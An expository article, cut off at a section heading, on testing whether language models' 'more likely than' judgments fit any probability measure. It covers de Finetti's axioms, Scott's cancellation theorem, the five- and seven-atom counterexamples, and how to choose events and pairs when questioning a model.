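# Testing whether language models' comparative plausibility judgments fit any probability

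## Comparative judgments and what it means for a probability to fit them

A comparative judgment of probability ranks two events without putting a number on either: A is more likely than B, B is more likely than A, or they are equally likely. Both people and language models, the programs behind chatbots, make such judgments. Whether a single assignment of probabilities could account for a whole collection of them is a mathematical question from the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

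Suppose a user asks a model about tomorrow's weather in Boston, and the model ranks a dry day as more likely than a rainy one. The user then asks whether "dry or snow" is more likely than "rain or snow". Snow appears in both options, so it should make no difference, and the model should rank "dry or snow" higher. If it ranks "rain or snow" higher instead, no set of probabilities agrees with both answers. The user can detect this inconsistency without knowing how the weather turns out.

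### Atoms, events and comparisons

Testing this properly requires a fixed list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For Boston, the list is *dry* (no precipitation), *rain* (rain without any snow) and *snow* (some snow, with or without rain). These outcomes are the test's atoms, meaning that it doesn't divide them any further. An event is any set of atoms, and it occurs when one of its atoms does. In *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019) give the example of a die, where the event "an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The union of two events contains every atom that belongs to either, so the union of "rain" and "snow" is "rain or snow". The complement of an event contains all the other atoms, so the complement of "dry" is also "rain or snow". Two events are disjoint when they share no atom.

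With *n* atoms there are 2ⁿ events, including the empty event, which cannot happen, and the certain event, which must. Three atoms give eight events, and four give 16. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) sorted a stock's daily return into four ranges and asked models about all 14 events that were neither empty nor certain, but asked for numbers rather than comparisons. An atom can also combine answers to several questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests outcomes such as rain in Boston tomorrow with no rain in New York and at least an hour of sun in Boston.

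"Dry is more likely than rain" is a strict comparison, while "dry is at least as likely as rain" is a weak one because it allows a tie. Mathematicians often take the weak kind as basic and define "A is more likely than B" to mean that A is at least as likely as B while B is not at least as likely as A. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, points out a flaw in this definition. Someone who learns that B entails A knows that A is at least as likely as B, but may have no opinion on whether B is at least as likely as A. The definition would wrongly count this person as judging A more likely than B. A test of a language model can avoid the problem by asking it to choose "more likely", "less likely" or "equally likely", and by recording a refusal to choose as no judgment.

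### When a probability fits the judgments

A probability measure gives every event a number, subject to three axioms:

1. The certain event has probability 1.
2. No event has a negative probability.
3. If A and B are disjoint, the probability of their union is P(A) + P(B).

When there are finitely many atoms, a measure amounts to a list of non-negative numbers, one for each atom, that add up to 1. By the third axiom, the probability of an event is the sum of the numbers for its atoms.

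A set of comparative judgments is *representable* when some probability measure gives A a higher value than B exactly when the model judges A more likely, and equal values when it judges them equally likely. Suppose the model ranks the six Boston events in the order below.

| Event, from most to least likely | One measure that fits | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|
| dry or rain | 0.97 | 0.70 |
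| dry or snow | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| rain or snow | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| dry | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| rain | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| snow | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Both columns follow the ranking from top to bottom, so the judgments are representable. But the probability of snow is 3% in one column and 30% in the other, because the ranking only limits each probability to a range. Dry has a probability above 1/3 because it is the likeliest of three atoms, and below 1/2 because its complement ranks above it. Snow can have any probability between 0 and 1/3. With more atoms, and so more comparisons, the range usually narrows, but a finite set of strict comparisons never reduces it to a single point.

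Now change one answer, so that the model ranks "rain or snow" above "dry or snow" while still ranking dry above rain. By the third axiom a fitting measure would need P(rain) + P(snow) > P(dry) + P(snow). Snow cancels, which leaves P(rain) > P(dry), the reverse of the other judgment. The set is not representable. Consider, however, the measure that gives dry 0.4, rain 0.4 and snow 0.2. It ties dry with rain and ties the two unions, and it agrees with the model everywhere else. It never places two events in the opposite order to the model's. Judgments of this sort are *almost representable*: no measure fits them, but some measure never ranks two events against them, though it may tie events that the model judged unequal. (Konek's use of the term is wider and takes in representable judgments too.)

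This standard is forgiving because a probability can tie two events even if the model ranked one above the other. If a model ranks dry above rain, rain above snow and snow above dry, its rankings form a cycle, but the measure that gives each atom 1/3 contradicts none of them. Some sets of judgments fail even with ties allowed. If a model judges each of the three atoms more likely than its own complement, each atom needs a probability of at least 1/2, and the three would add up to at least 1.5 instead of 1.

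Under the definition above, a pair without a judgment places no constraint on the probability. In Konek's example, a game show has a car behind one of three doors, *a*, *b* or *c*. A contestant thinks *a* likelier than *b* and *b* likelier than *c*, but has no view on whether *a* is likelier than "*b* or *c*". Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit these judgments, and so do 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, although only the first set makes *a* likelier than "*b* or *c*". Konek calls this kind of fit strong agreement and reserves "full" representability for judgments that cover every pair. Much of the classical theory concerns only the complete case. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) treats the partial case as a separate representation problem, and a language model that may decline to answer belongs to the partial case.

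Representable judgments can also be absurd, because representability requires the judgments to be consistent with one another but not accurate. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly coherent, even though they are terrible.

### Three things called a model's probability

The phrase "the model's probability of rain" has at least three meanings in the literature, and results about one do not necessarily hold for the others.

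A model's probability can mean, first, a token probability, which comes from the way the model writes. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) in its vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, especially at a high temperature setting, which makes the probabilities more even.

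Token probabilities are probabilities of pieces of text, and Keeling and Street argue that nobody has a sound rule for converting them into probabilities of events. A model can affirm something with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the figure for "Yes" alone is too low. Adding up the synonyms still leaves it unclear how to count "probably", or words that don't answer the question. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability that falls outside the meanings an experimenter has declared in advance. Rewording the question also changes the figures. The gap between token probabilities and event probabilities is even wider for comparisons. Asked whether dry or rain is more likely, a model might put 99% of its token probability on the word "dry" even if the two outcomes are almost equally likely, at 0.49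 and 0.48, because the 99% reflects how regularly the model gives that answer rather than the chance of a dry day.

A stated probability is a number that the model writes when someone asks how likely an event is. This number is randomly sampled too, so it can vary from run to run. Researchers have compared the calibration of stated and token probabilities, meaning whether things given 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions about which kind is better calibrated. It finds that the result can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

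Finally, the model's comparisons can imply probabilities. If the judgments are not representable, no probability measure fits them, so they imply none. In the Boston table, the comparisons put the probability of a dry day between 1/3 and 1/2. The same model could state 0.6 for a dry day, which is outside that range. A test that mixed the two kinds of answer would count this mismatch between formats as a fault in the comparisons.

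Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, similarly distinguish what a model states from what its answers jointly imply. For each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening for kidney disease, they asked a model 16 different questions: requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions, and bets at given odds. They then inferred one hidden number per case and checked how well it predicted answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it predicted those answers well, and the stated probability was a fairly good measurement of the hidden number. This somewhat supports the many published tests that rely on stated probabilities. It doesn't establish that a model's judgments fit a probability, because the method gives each case its own number and doesn't test whether the numbers for "rain", "snow" and "rain or snow" add up.

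### Why ask for comparisons

The simplest reason to ask for comparisons rather than numbers is that a comparison needs no numerical scale. The philosopher Patrick Suppes held that people can make comparisons directly but cannot produce numbers in the same way. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) cite this view in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, along with the claim that people's comparisons are more stable over time than their point estimates. For models, there is more direct evidence that numbers cause trouble. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, describe models' probability estimates as coarse and biased towards common figures. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, report that GPT-4 gave the same confidence score, 0.9, to half of all examples across 12 datasets. Two events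 that both get 0.9 look tied, even if the model would rank one above the other when asked to compare them.

Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, then converted the replies into scores with rating methods like those used in chess. On average, these scores were better than directly stated ones at identifying which answers to trust, by 3.5% on their measure. The models are now old, and they compared their confidence in their own answers, not the plausibility of events in the world. The rating methods also treat circular preferences as noise, whereas a test of representability has to count them as evidence against a fit. Wang and colleagues tried a similar pairwise scheme for labelling training data but preferred another method, which used computing power more efficiently.

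Comparisons also ask less, and so they separate two kinds of failure. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two disjoint ranges of a stock's return and 0.8167 to their union. The parts add up to 0.7833, so the stated probabilities break the third axiom. Their order is unobjectionable, though: the union comes first, then the larger part, then the smaller. Numbers that satisfy the axioms always yield a representable order, but a representable order can come from numbers that do not. A model that fails on numbers alone may simply be handling the scale badly. A model whose comparisons fail has a problem that no relabelling of the scale can cure. (An order read off stated numbers is still not the same as an order that the model gives when asked to compare, and the two need separate tests.)

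A person may also abstain from comparing two outcomes. Konek, for example, has no opinion on which is more likely, copper topping £2 a pound in 2025 or nickel topping £3, and does not regard them as equally likely either. Two precise numbers cannot represent this, because either they are equal or one is larger. Calling two outcomes equally likely commits a person to ranking one side higher once a further outcome with some chance of happening is added to it, whereas having no opinion does not. Some philosophers hold that people with thin evidence *ought* to leave such comparisons open, and that filling them in means pretending to have information they lack. A comparative test can allow abstentions, but each one removes a constraint and makes the test easier to pass.

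The last reason to test comparisons is that they may be more basic than numerical probabilities. The mathematician Bernard Koopman called comparisons an expression of "the primordial intuition of probability" and thought numbers were constructed from them. For Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, being more confident of A than of B roughly meant preferring a dollar bet on A to a dollar bet on B. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) also constructs a unique probability function from comparisons, under assumptions that an example with three kinds of weather is far too simple to meet. If these writers are right, a test that starts from stated numbers skips the judgments that underlie them. Philosophers dispute whether credences, or degrees of belief, reduce to comparisons, but the test does not depend on the answer.

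Testing whether comparative judgments fit a probability depends on knowing which conditions to check. Andrews stresses the value of "if and only if" theorems, which give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A model that meets all of these conditions cannot fail any further test of the same kind on the same answers. If the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, it still could. The complete list of conditions for comparative judgments took some time to find.

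*The Axioms of Subjective Probability* (Fishburn, 1986) dates the subject's pioneering era to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Koopman. In work from 1937 and 1951, de Finetti set out a few simple axioms for comparisons, including transitivity, and conjectured that any complete ranking of events that obeyed them would fit some probability measure. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this with a ranking of events built from five atoms. They also supplied the stronger condition needed, and in 1964 Dana Scott restated it in the simpler algebraic form that later logics of comparative probability build on.

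## The conditions that comparative judgments must satisfy

De Finetti's conjecture concerned rankings that cover every pair of events, with ties allowed. Konek gives his five axioms, which in words are these:

1. *Nontriviality.* The certain event is more likely than the empty event.
2. *Nonnegativity.* Every event is at least as likely as the empty event.
3. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
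4. *Totality.* Of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
5. *Quasi-additivity.* If C shares no atom with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

A complete ranking that fits some probability measure has to satisfy all five conditions. Every measure gives the certain event 1, the empty event 0 and no event less than 0, so nontriviality and nonnegativity hold. Transitivity and totality hold for events because they hold for numbers. Quasi-additivity holds because C adds the same amount, P(C), to both sides, as snow did in the Boston example.

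Ibeling and colleagues show that quasi-additivity amounts to a simple rule: to compare two events, remove the atoms they share and compare what remains. Two familiar principles follow. First, a whole is at least as likely as any of its parts, because removing the shared atoms leaves no atoms in the part. Second, if A is more likely than B, then "not B" is more likely than "not A", because the atoms that A has and B lacks are exactly the atoms that "not B" has and "not A" lacks.

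The axioms are also sufficient with up to four atoms, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed, but not with five or more. A test built on four ranges of a stock's return, like the one Andrews and Sarkar ran with stated numbers, would not need to check any further conditions if the model ranked every pair of events.

### The counterexample on five atoms

With the atoms numbered 1 to 5, "{1, 3} over {2, 4, 5}" means that the event containing atoms 1 and 3 is judged more likely than the event containing atoms 2, 4 and 5. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) presents the problem through four judgments. The last column gives each side's total when the atoms weigh 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3.

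| Judgment | What a fitting measure would need | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} over {2, 4, 5} | p₁ + p₃ > p₂ + p₄ + p₅ | 14 and 14 |
| {2, 4} over {1, 5} | p₂ + p₄ > p₁ + p₅ | 11 and 11 |
| {2, 5} over {3, 4} | p₂ + p₅ > p₃ + p₄ | 10 and 10 |
| {4, 5} over {2} | p₄ + p₅ > p₂ | 7 and 7 |

The left sides of the four inequalities add up to p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃ + 2p₄ + 2p₅, and so do the right sides. If a measure satisfied all four inequalities, this sum would be larger than itself, so no such measure exists.

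Adding the inequalities two at a time shows why de Finetti's axioms don't rule this out. The top two give p₃ > 2p₅ and the bottom two give 2p₅ > p₃, so the judgments contradict each other about whether atom 3 is more than twice as likely as atom 5. The axioms apply only to comparisons between events on the list, and no event on the list represents 2p₅ because an event can contain an atom at most once.

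Adding a fair coin would expose the contradiction. Suppose that each atom splits into a heads half and a tails half, and that the person or model judges the two halves equally likely. The event "3 and heads" can then be compared with "5". Under de Finetti's axioms, the top two judgments imply that it ranks above "5", and the bottom two imply that it ranks below. Ibeling and colleagues prove the general version. Their logic of comparative probability needs no conditions beyond de Finetti's once it has a rule, called polarization, that allows such splitting. Savage had similarly shown that de Finetti's axioms are enough on infinite sets that divide into any number of equally likely parts. A short list of weather outcomes has no such parts unless the tester adds them.

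The four judgments belong to a full ranking of all 32 events, which can be built from the weights in the table. Dividing the weights by their total of 28 gives the probabilities 8/28, 7/28, 6/28, 4/28 and 3/28. Ranking the events by these probabilities leaves nine tied pairs, which are the four in the table and five others formed by adding the same atoms to both sides of one of those four. For example, the tie between {2} and {4, 5} also ties {1, 2} with {1, 4, 5}. If the four ties are broken as in the table and the other five are broken to match, the resulting ranking satisfies every axiom, but no probability measure fits it. The ranking is still almost representable, because no event is ranked above another that has a higher probability under the original weights.

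So the violation comes entirely from how the near-ties are broken. Of the 16 ways to break the four basic ties, 14 are representable. The exceptions are the pattern in the table and the pattern with all four judgments reversed. If only the last judgment is reversed, so that {2} ranks above {4, 5}, weights of 82, 73, 62, 40 and 30 (out of 287) fit the whole ranking. Christian, Conder and Slinko make the same point about Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's example in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings*. In that example, the weights that produce the ties are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 (out of 16), and swapping the two middle events of the ranking makes it representable.

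A failure to fit any probability should be interpreted cautiously, because it can occur even when the answers come from one. Suppose an answerer gives five outcomes probabilities of exactly 8/28, 7/28, 6/28, 4/28 and 3/28, and settles each of the four ties by tossing a coin. One time in eight, its answers will fit no probability.

### Cancellation and Scott's theorem

The problem in the table has a general form. Call a set of judgments *balanced* when every atom occurs as often on the "more likely" side as on the "less likely" side, counting a judgment several times if necessary. A tie can be entered in either direction. In the table, atoms 1 and 3 occur once on each side, and atoms 2, 4 and 5 occur twice on each side. Konek points out that whichever outcome occurs, a balanced set has as many true events on one side as on the other. So it makes no sense to judge every event on one side at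 least as likely as its counterpart, and at least one of them more likely. A *cancellation condition* requires that a balanced set contain no strict judgment.

Scott's theorem says that, with finitely many atoms, a ranking is representable if and only if it satisfies nontriviality, nonnegativity, totality and cancellation, which requires that no balanced set of its judgments contain a strict one. Transitivity and quasi-additivity are not listed because cancellation implies them. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is a balanced set, since each event occurs once on each side. So is "A over B" together with "B or C" over "A or C", if C is disjoint from A and B.

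The addition above gives one half of the proof. If a measure fits the ranking, the two sides of a balanced set have equal total probability, so the set cannot contain a strict judgment, which would make the totals unequal.

The other half uses geometry to show that a measure exists whenever there are no such sets. Each event becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which atoms it contains, and each judgment becomes the row for the likelier event minus the row for the other. "{4, 5} over {2}" becomes (0, −1, 0, 1, 1). Each judgment is then an arrow in a space with one dimension per atom. A measure is a row of weights, and multiplying each weight by the matching entry of the arrow and adding the results gives the difference in probability between the two events. Fitting the ranking means finding weights that give every strict judgment a positive result and every tie a result of zero. Geometrically,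 this means finding a flat sheet through the origin (a hyperplane) that contains all the ties and has all the strict arrows on one side.

Scott looks for this sheet, a hyperplane, between two regions. One contains every non-negative combination of the "at least as likely" judgments. The other contains every weighted average of the reversed strict judgments. If the regions do not overlap, a standard theorem guarantees that a hyperplane separates them, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights. Nonnegativity ensures that no weight is negative, nontriviality makes the total positive, and dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

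If the regions overlap, some combination of the judgments' arrows equals some average of the reversed arrows of strict judgments. Moving everything to one side gives a weighted sum of arrows that equals zero and includes at least one strict judgment. Every entry in every arrow is −1, 0 or 1, so the weights can be whole numbers. The judgments then form a balanced set containing a strict judgment, which the theorem's condition rules out.

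Konek also reads the arrows as bets. "A over B" is a bet that pays one unit if A happens and costs one unit if B happens, and someone who judges A more likely should regard it as favourable. A balanced set is a package of bets whose payoffs sum to zero whatever happens. Someone who holds all the judgments in the set, at least one of which is strict, must regard this package as strictly better than nothing.

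The proof is useful for testing because it shows that either some measure fits the answers or there is a *certificate*, a list of judgments with whole-number weights that proves no measure can. Anyone can check a measure or a certificate by hand. Finding one is harder, but it can be done by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, without going through the possible lists one by one.

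### How long a certificate can be

Conder and Slinko, who work with rankings that have no ties, follow Fishburn in numbering the cancellation conditions by how many judgments each involves. Under Cₘ, no *m* distinct strict judgments form a balanced set, whatever whole-number weights they are given. De Finetti's axioms already imply C₂ and C₃, so C₄ is the first condition that adds anything to them, and the five-atom example violates it.

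Let f(*n*) be the index of the highest condition needed for *n* atoms, meaning the smallest *k* such that every ranking that obeys de Finetti's axioms and C₄ up to Cₖ is representable. Fishburn proved that f(5) = 4 and that f(*n*) is always at least *n* − 1. It is also at most *n* + 1, because the arrows are in *n* dimensions, and whenever a longer list of them cancels, some *n* + 1 or fewer cancel among themselves.

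Fishburn conjectured that the lower limit, *n* − 1, was always the right answer. Conder and Slinko confirmed this for six atoms, where f(6) = 5, and refuted it for seven. Their example starts from atoms with weights 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, which tie the two events in each of these judgments:

- {2, 3} over {1, 4}
- {1, 5} over {3, 4}
- {1, 3} over {2, 6, 7}
- {4, 5, 7} over {1, 2}
- {2, 4, 6} over {1, 3, 7}
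- {1, 3, 6} over {2, 4, 5}
- {2, 4, 7} over {3, 5, 6}

Any six of these judgments fit some probability, but all seven together do not, because every atom occurs equally often on the two sides. The full ranking built around them satisfies C₄, C₅ and C₆ but not C₇, so f(7) is at least 7. Given the upper limit, it must be 7 or 8. Conder and Slinko conjectured that f(*n*) = *n* for all *n* ≥ 7. They also found a seven-atom ranking in which the shortest contradiction uses one of its seven judgments twice, so a search that counts each judgment only once can miss a violation.

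Because f(*n*) keeps growing, no finite list of rules about comparisons can guarantee that a ranking fits a probability for every number of atoms, unless one allows a device like the coin toss. Ibeling and colleagues prove this from Fishburn's lower limit. A tester who checks a fixed list of rules will therefore, at some number of atoms, pass rankings that fit no probability.

### How common such rankings are

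Conder and Slinko also counted the rankings by computer, correcting Fishburn's earlier figure of 561 for five atoms. The table combines their results with Christian and colleagues' results for three and four atoms. It covers complete rankings without ties that satisfy de Finetti's axioms.

| Atoms | All rankings | Representable | Almost representable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
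| 4 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 40,055 | 5,202 |

These figures count only rankings that put the atoms in one fixed order, such as from most to least likely. As *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) notes, fixing the order divides the number of rankings by *n*!, the number of ways to arrange *n* atoms. Without this restriction, there are 65,520 rankings on five atoms and about 122 million on six.

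The gap between the columns has a geometric explanation. With three atoms, all possible probability measures form a triangle. The lines on which two events are equally probable cut the triangle into 12 regions, one for each representable ranking, counting every order of the atoms. Crossing a line reverses the ranking of the events that tie on it. With more atoms, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional solid, but each representable ranking still has its own region. The 30 problem rankings on five atoms satisfy all of de Finetti's axioms but have no region, because no probability measure produces them.

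Among rankings that satisfy de Finetti's axioms, the share that are not representable rises from 5.5% with five atoms to 27% with six. The axioms therefore quickly become a worse stand-in for representability as atoms are added. These percentages are not a careless answerer's failure rates, because someone who answered at random would almost never satisfy the axioms, and someone with well-separated probabilities would never come near the rankings that are not representable.

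The 5,202 rankings in the last column are more serious than the near-ties of the five-atom example. Conder and Slinko prove that when a ranking is almost representable, the tying measure ties every judgment in every certificate against it. These 5,202 rankings have no tying measure, so any probability reverses at least one of their judgments. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found that a set of judgments fails to be even almost representable exactly when it contains a list in which every atom occurs strictly more often on the "less likely" side. The weather judgments that put each of dry, rain and snow above its own complement form such a list, because each atom occurs once on the "more likely" side and twice on the "less likely" side.

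Most of the failures involve only a few judgments. Of the 45,257 six-atom rankings that are not representable, 44,987 violate C₄, and the other 270 satisfy C₄ but violate C₅. Each of these 45,257 rankings has a certificate that uses no judgment more than once.

### Sorting violations by their certificates

The length of the shortest certificate gives a natural way to classify inconsistent answers, and it lines up with the older axioms.

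| Judgments needed | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One | "snow" over "rain or snow" | A part cannot be likelier than the whole |
| Two | "dry" over "rain"; "rain or snow" over "dry or snow" | Quasi-additivity |
| Three | "dry" over "rain"; "rain" over "snow"; "snow" over "dry" | Transitivity |
| Four or more | The five-atom example | Only cancellation |

The single judgment that "snow" is more likely than "rain or snow" is not balanced, because rain occurs only on the "less likely" side. Nonnegativity balances it by adding "rain is at least as likely as nothing", which a tester doesn't need to ask about. Since judgments of this kind can always be added, a certificate is any list that contains a strict judgment and in which no atom occurs more often on the "more likely" side than on the "less likely" side.

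Apart from lists that use this allowance, every two-judgment certificate consists of two conflicting answers to the same question. The repetition may be literal, as when a model ranks dry above rain and later rain above dry. It may also be less obvious, because the events share an atom or because one judgment compares the complements of the events in the other, as when a model ranks A above B and also "not A" above "not B". The weather example has both features, because with three atoms "rain or snow" is the complement of "dry", and "dry or snow" is the complement of "rain".

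Every three-judgment certificate is a cycle, but the cycle may be hidden until atoms are added to both events in a judgment. For example, with six atoms, the judgments {1, 2} over {3, 4}, {3, 5} over {1, 6}, and {4, 6} over {2, 5} form a certificate because each atom occurs once on each side. No event occurs twice, so a search for chains of the form "A over B, B over C" finds nothing. Adding atom 5 to both events in the first judgment, atom 4 in the second and atom 1 in the third gives the cycle {1, 2, 5} over {3, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5} over {1, 4, 6}, and {1, 4, 6} over {1, 2, 5}.

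A complete ranking can obey all of de Finetti's axioms and still contain a set of four or more judgments that no probability fits. A tester cannot find these violations by checking the familiar rules of probability one at a time. They are also the hardest to spot by intuition, as readers can confirm by looking at the seven judgments above. A cycle of four events is not an example, because when every pair has been judged, a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three, which already breaks the axioms.

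### When some pairs have no judgment

The discussion so far assumed a complete ranking. If a model may decline to compare two events, its ranking can be incomplete, and de Finetti's axioms are then neither necessary nor sufficient for the ranking to fit a probability.

Answers that fit a probability can still violate the axioms. Konek's game-show contestant ranked door *a* above door *b* but had no view on "*a* or *c*" against "*b* or *c*". These few judgments fit a probability, but they break quasi-additivity as de Finetti wrote it, which requires the second judgment to accompany the first. Checking the axioms can also fail to expose answers that fit no probability. In the six-atom example, the contradiction became a cycle only through events such as {3, 4, 5}, so there is no cycle to find if the model was never asked about those events.

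The remedy is to apply cancellation directly to the judgments the model gave. Konek listed the exact condition for this kind of fit as an open question, and *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* answers it. Provided that at least one judgment is strict, a single measure fits the whole set if and only if the set contains no certificate, in the sense given above, with nonnegativity assumed. The condition does not require totality, and the paper takes strict and weak judgments as separate inputs, which suits a test that allows refusals. The paper adds that a similar condition could have been extracted, with a little work, from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's 1959 article. The limit on length also still holds, so with *n* atoms, no certificate needs more than *n* + 1 distinct judgments.

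Under this standard, an abstention never counts against the model. David Ríos Insua in 1992, and Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer in 2014, studied a stricter one. They asked when a *set* of probability measures can represent incomplete judgments, so that A is judged at least as likely as B exactly when every measure in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. The model must therefore make any comparison on which all the measures agree.

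*Generalized finite cancellation* secures this, together with nontriviality, nonnegativity and the requirement that every event be at least as likely as itself. It applies to any list of the answerer's judgments of the form "X is at least as likely as Y". If adding *k* copies of "A is at least as likely as B" would make the list balanced, for some whole number *k*, then the answerer must judge B at least as likely as A.

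The number *k* matters when a model leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a model judges {1, 3} at least as likely as {2, 4}, and {1, 4} at least as likely as {2, 3}. Adding the two gives 2p₁ ≥ 2p₂, so atom 1 must be at least as likely as atom 2. To balance the list, "2 is at least as likely as 1" has to enter it twice, but Scott's condition lets a missing comparison enter only once. That is enough for a complete ranking, because the model must rank atoms 1 and 2, and ranking 2 strictly above 1 produces a certificate. But if the model abstains on the pair, it can satisfy Scott's condition without judging 1 at least as likely as 2. *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability* proves that the generalized condition is stronger than Scott's, which earlier writers had suggested but not shown.

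A tester has to choose the standard before looking at the answers, because the choice determines whether a missing comparison can count as a fault. In the five-atom example, suppose the model gives the first three judgments but does not compare {4, 5} with {2}. Some probability measure fits these answers, so they are representable. They fail the stricter standard, though, because the three judgments together require {2} to be at least as likely as {4, 5}. A model that leaves out one judgment from every certificate in this way will always pass the weaker test. Only the generalized condition detects that the other answers already imply the missing comparison.

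## Choosing the events and asking the model to compare them

The cancellation conditions apply to sets of atoms, but a tester has to question a language model in sentences. Before computing anything, the tester has to choose events whose relations are beyond dispute and ask about them in a way that neither creates nor hides contradictions.

### Events with known relations

The simplest way to get atoms is to cut a quantity into ranges. Andrews and Sarkar divided each stock's daily return by its recent standard deviation and split the result into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1. Every return falls in exactly one range, so anyone can tell which events overlap without knowing anything about the market.

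A contest with one winner works too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Brazil, France, Germany or Italy will win the World Cup. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, but they don't cover a win by any other team. This doesn't matter if the questions only compare unions of the four. But the complement of "Brazil" includes the missing teams, so a test that uses "not" needs a fifth atom for "any other team".

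Everyday scenarios are riskier because nobody can write down their atoms with certainty, so answers that look inconsistent are only weak evidence that the model's judgments fit no probability. For example, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses short situations with two possible outcomes each, and notes that the two need not exclude each other or cover every case.

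A list of atoms can also be complete for the near future but incomplete for later dates. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns up to ten years ahead, and a company may leave the stock exchange before then. They told the model to assume that the stock would still be trading, which keeps the ranges exhaustive as long as every question repeats the assumption.

The model should not know the outcome. If it does, one atom is certain and the rest are impossible, and its answers will be consistent simply because it knows what happened. Andrews and Sarkar therefore chose trading days after the release of their main model, GPT-OSS-120B. Future events are even safer. Web search should be off, as it was in Jhang's study, because a model that searches may find different evidence each time.

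Dice, cards and urns have the opposite drawback, since the model can calculate the odds. Suppose a wheel has 28 equal slots, and the numbers 1 to 5 occupy 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 of them. These are the weights behind the five-atom counterexample. A competent model will add up the slots and report a tie in all four critical comparisons. This shows that it can add, but not how it judges plausibility without being given the odds. The wheel is still useful as a control, because a model that fails on it has probably misunderstood the instructions.

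### How many pairs to ask

Quasi-additivity makes a comparison depend only on the atoms that the two events do not share, so the essential questions concern disjoint pairs. Each atom can go into A, into B or into neither, which makes 3ⁿ arrangements. Leaving out the one where both events are empty, and counting "A against B" and "B against A" once, gives (3ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs. One event is empty in 2ⁿ − 1 of these. The number of disjoint pairs worth asking about is therefore

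(3ⁿ − 1)/2 − (2ⁿ − 1).

The table adds overlapping pairs, in which the events share at least one atom but neither contains the other, and nested pairs, in which one event contains the other. The empty and certain events are left out.

| Atoms | Disjoint pairs | Overlapping pairs | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 90 | 195 | 150 |
| 6 | 301 | 1,050 | 540 |

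The number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable. Two days of stock returns, with each day's return divided into four ranges, make 16 atoms and more than 21 million pairs of disjoint events. For questions spanning several days, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a structured selection of events, such as a rise on both days. A comparative test can select pairs in the same way, but it will miss any contradiction that depends on a pair it left out.

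Overlapping pairs test quasi-additivity. If a model answers each disjoint question once, no two answers compare the same sets of atoms after shared atoms are removed, so the contradiction in the Boston example cannot appear. Suppose a model uses a crude shortcut, ranking events by their most likely atom and calling them equally likely if they share that atom. With five atoms, its answers on disjoint pairs fit a probability with weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On overlapping pairs, however, it calls "dry or rain" and "dry or snow" equally likely while ranking rain above snow, and no probability can fit both answers.

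Nested pairs are worth including, even though they look easy, because people often get them wrong. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rank "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. The errors suggested that people were averaging the two likelihoods, so adding an unlikely alternative made the combined event seem less likely. A handful of nested questions will show whether a model does the same.

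Testing C₄ requires at least five atoms, because with four or fewer, any complete ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms fits some probability. The atoms' probabilities must also make the critical comparisons close, since the five-atom violation arises from broken near-ties. If one atom had a probability of 0.9, at least two of the four comparisons in the counterexample would be easy, and a model that answered those correctly could not produce the violation.

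When the events are ranges of a quantity, the tester can easily make two of them almost equally probable by moving the boundaries. Answers are least dependable for such pairs. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two statements was more probable, its accuracy rose and its uncertainty fell as the gap between the correct probabilities widened. Pairs with almost equal probabilities therefore need more repetitions than other pairs.

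### Putting a union into a sentence

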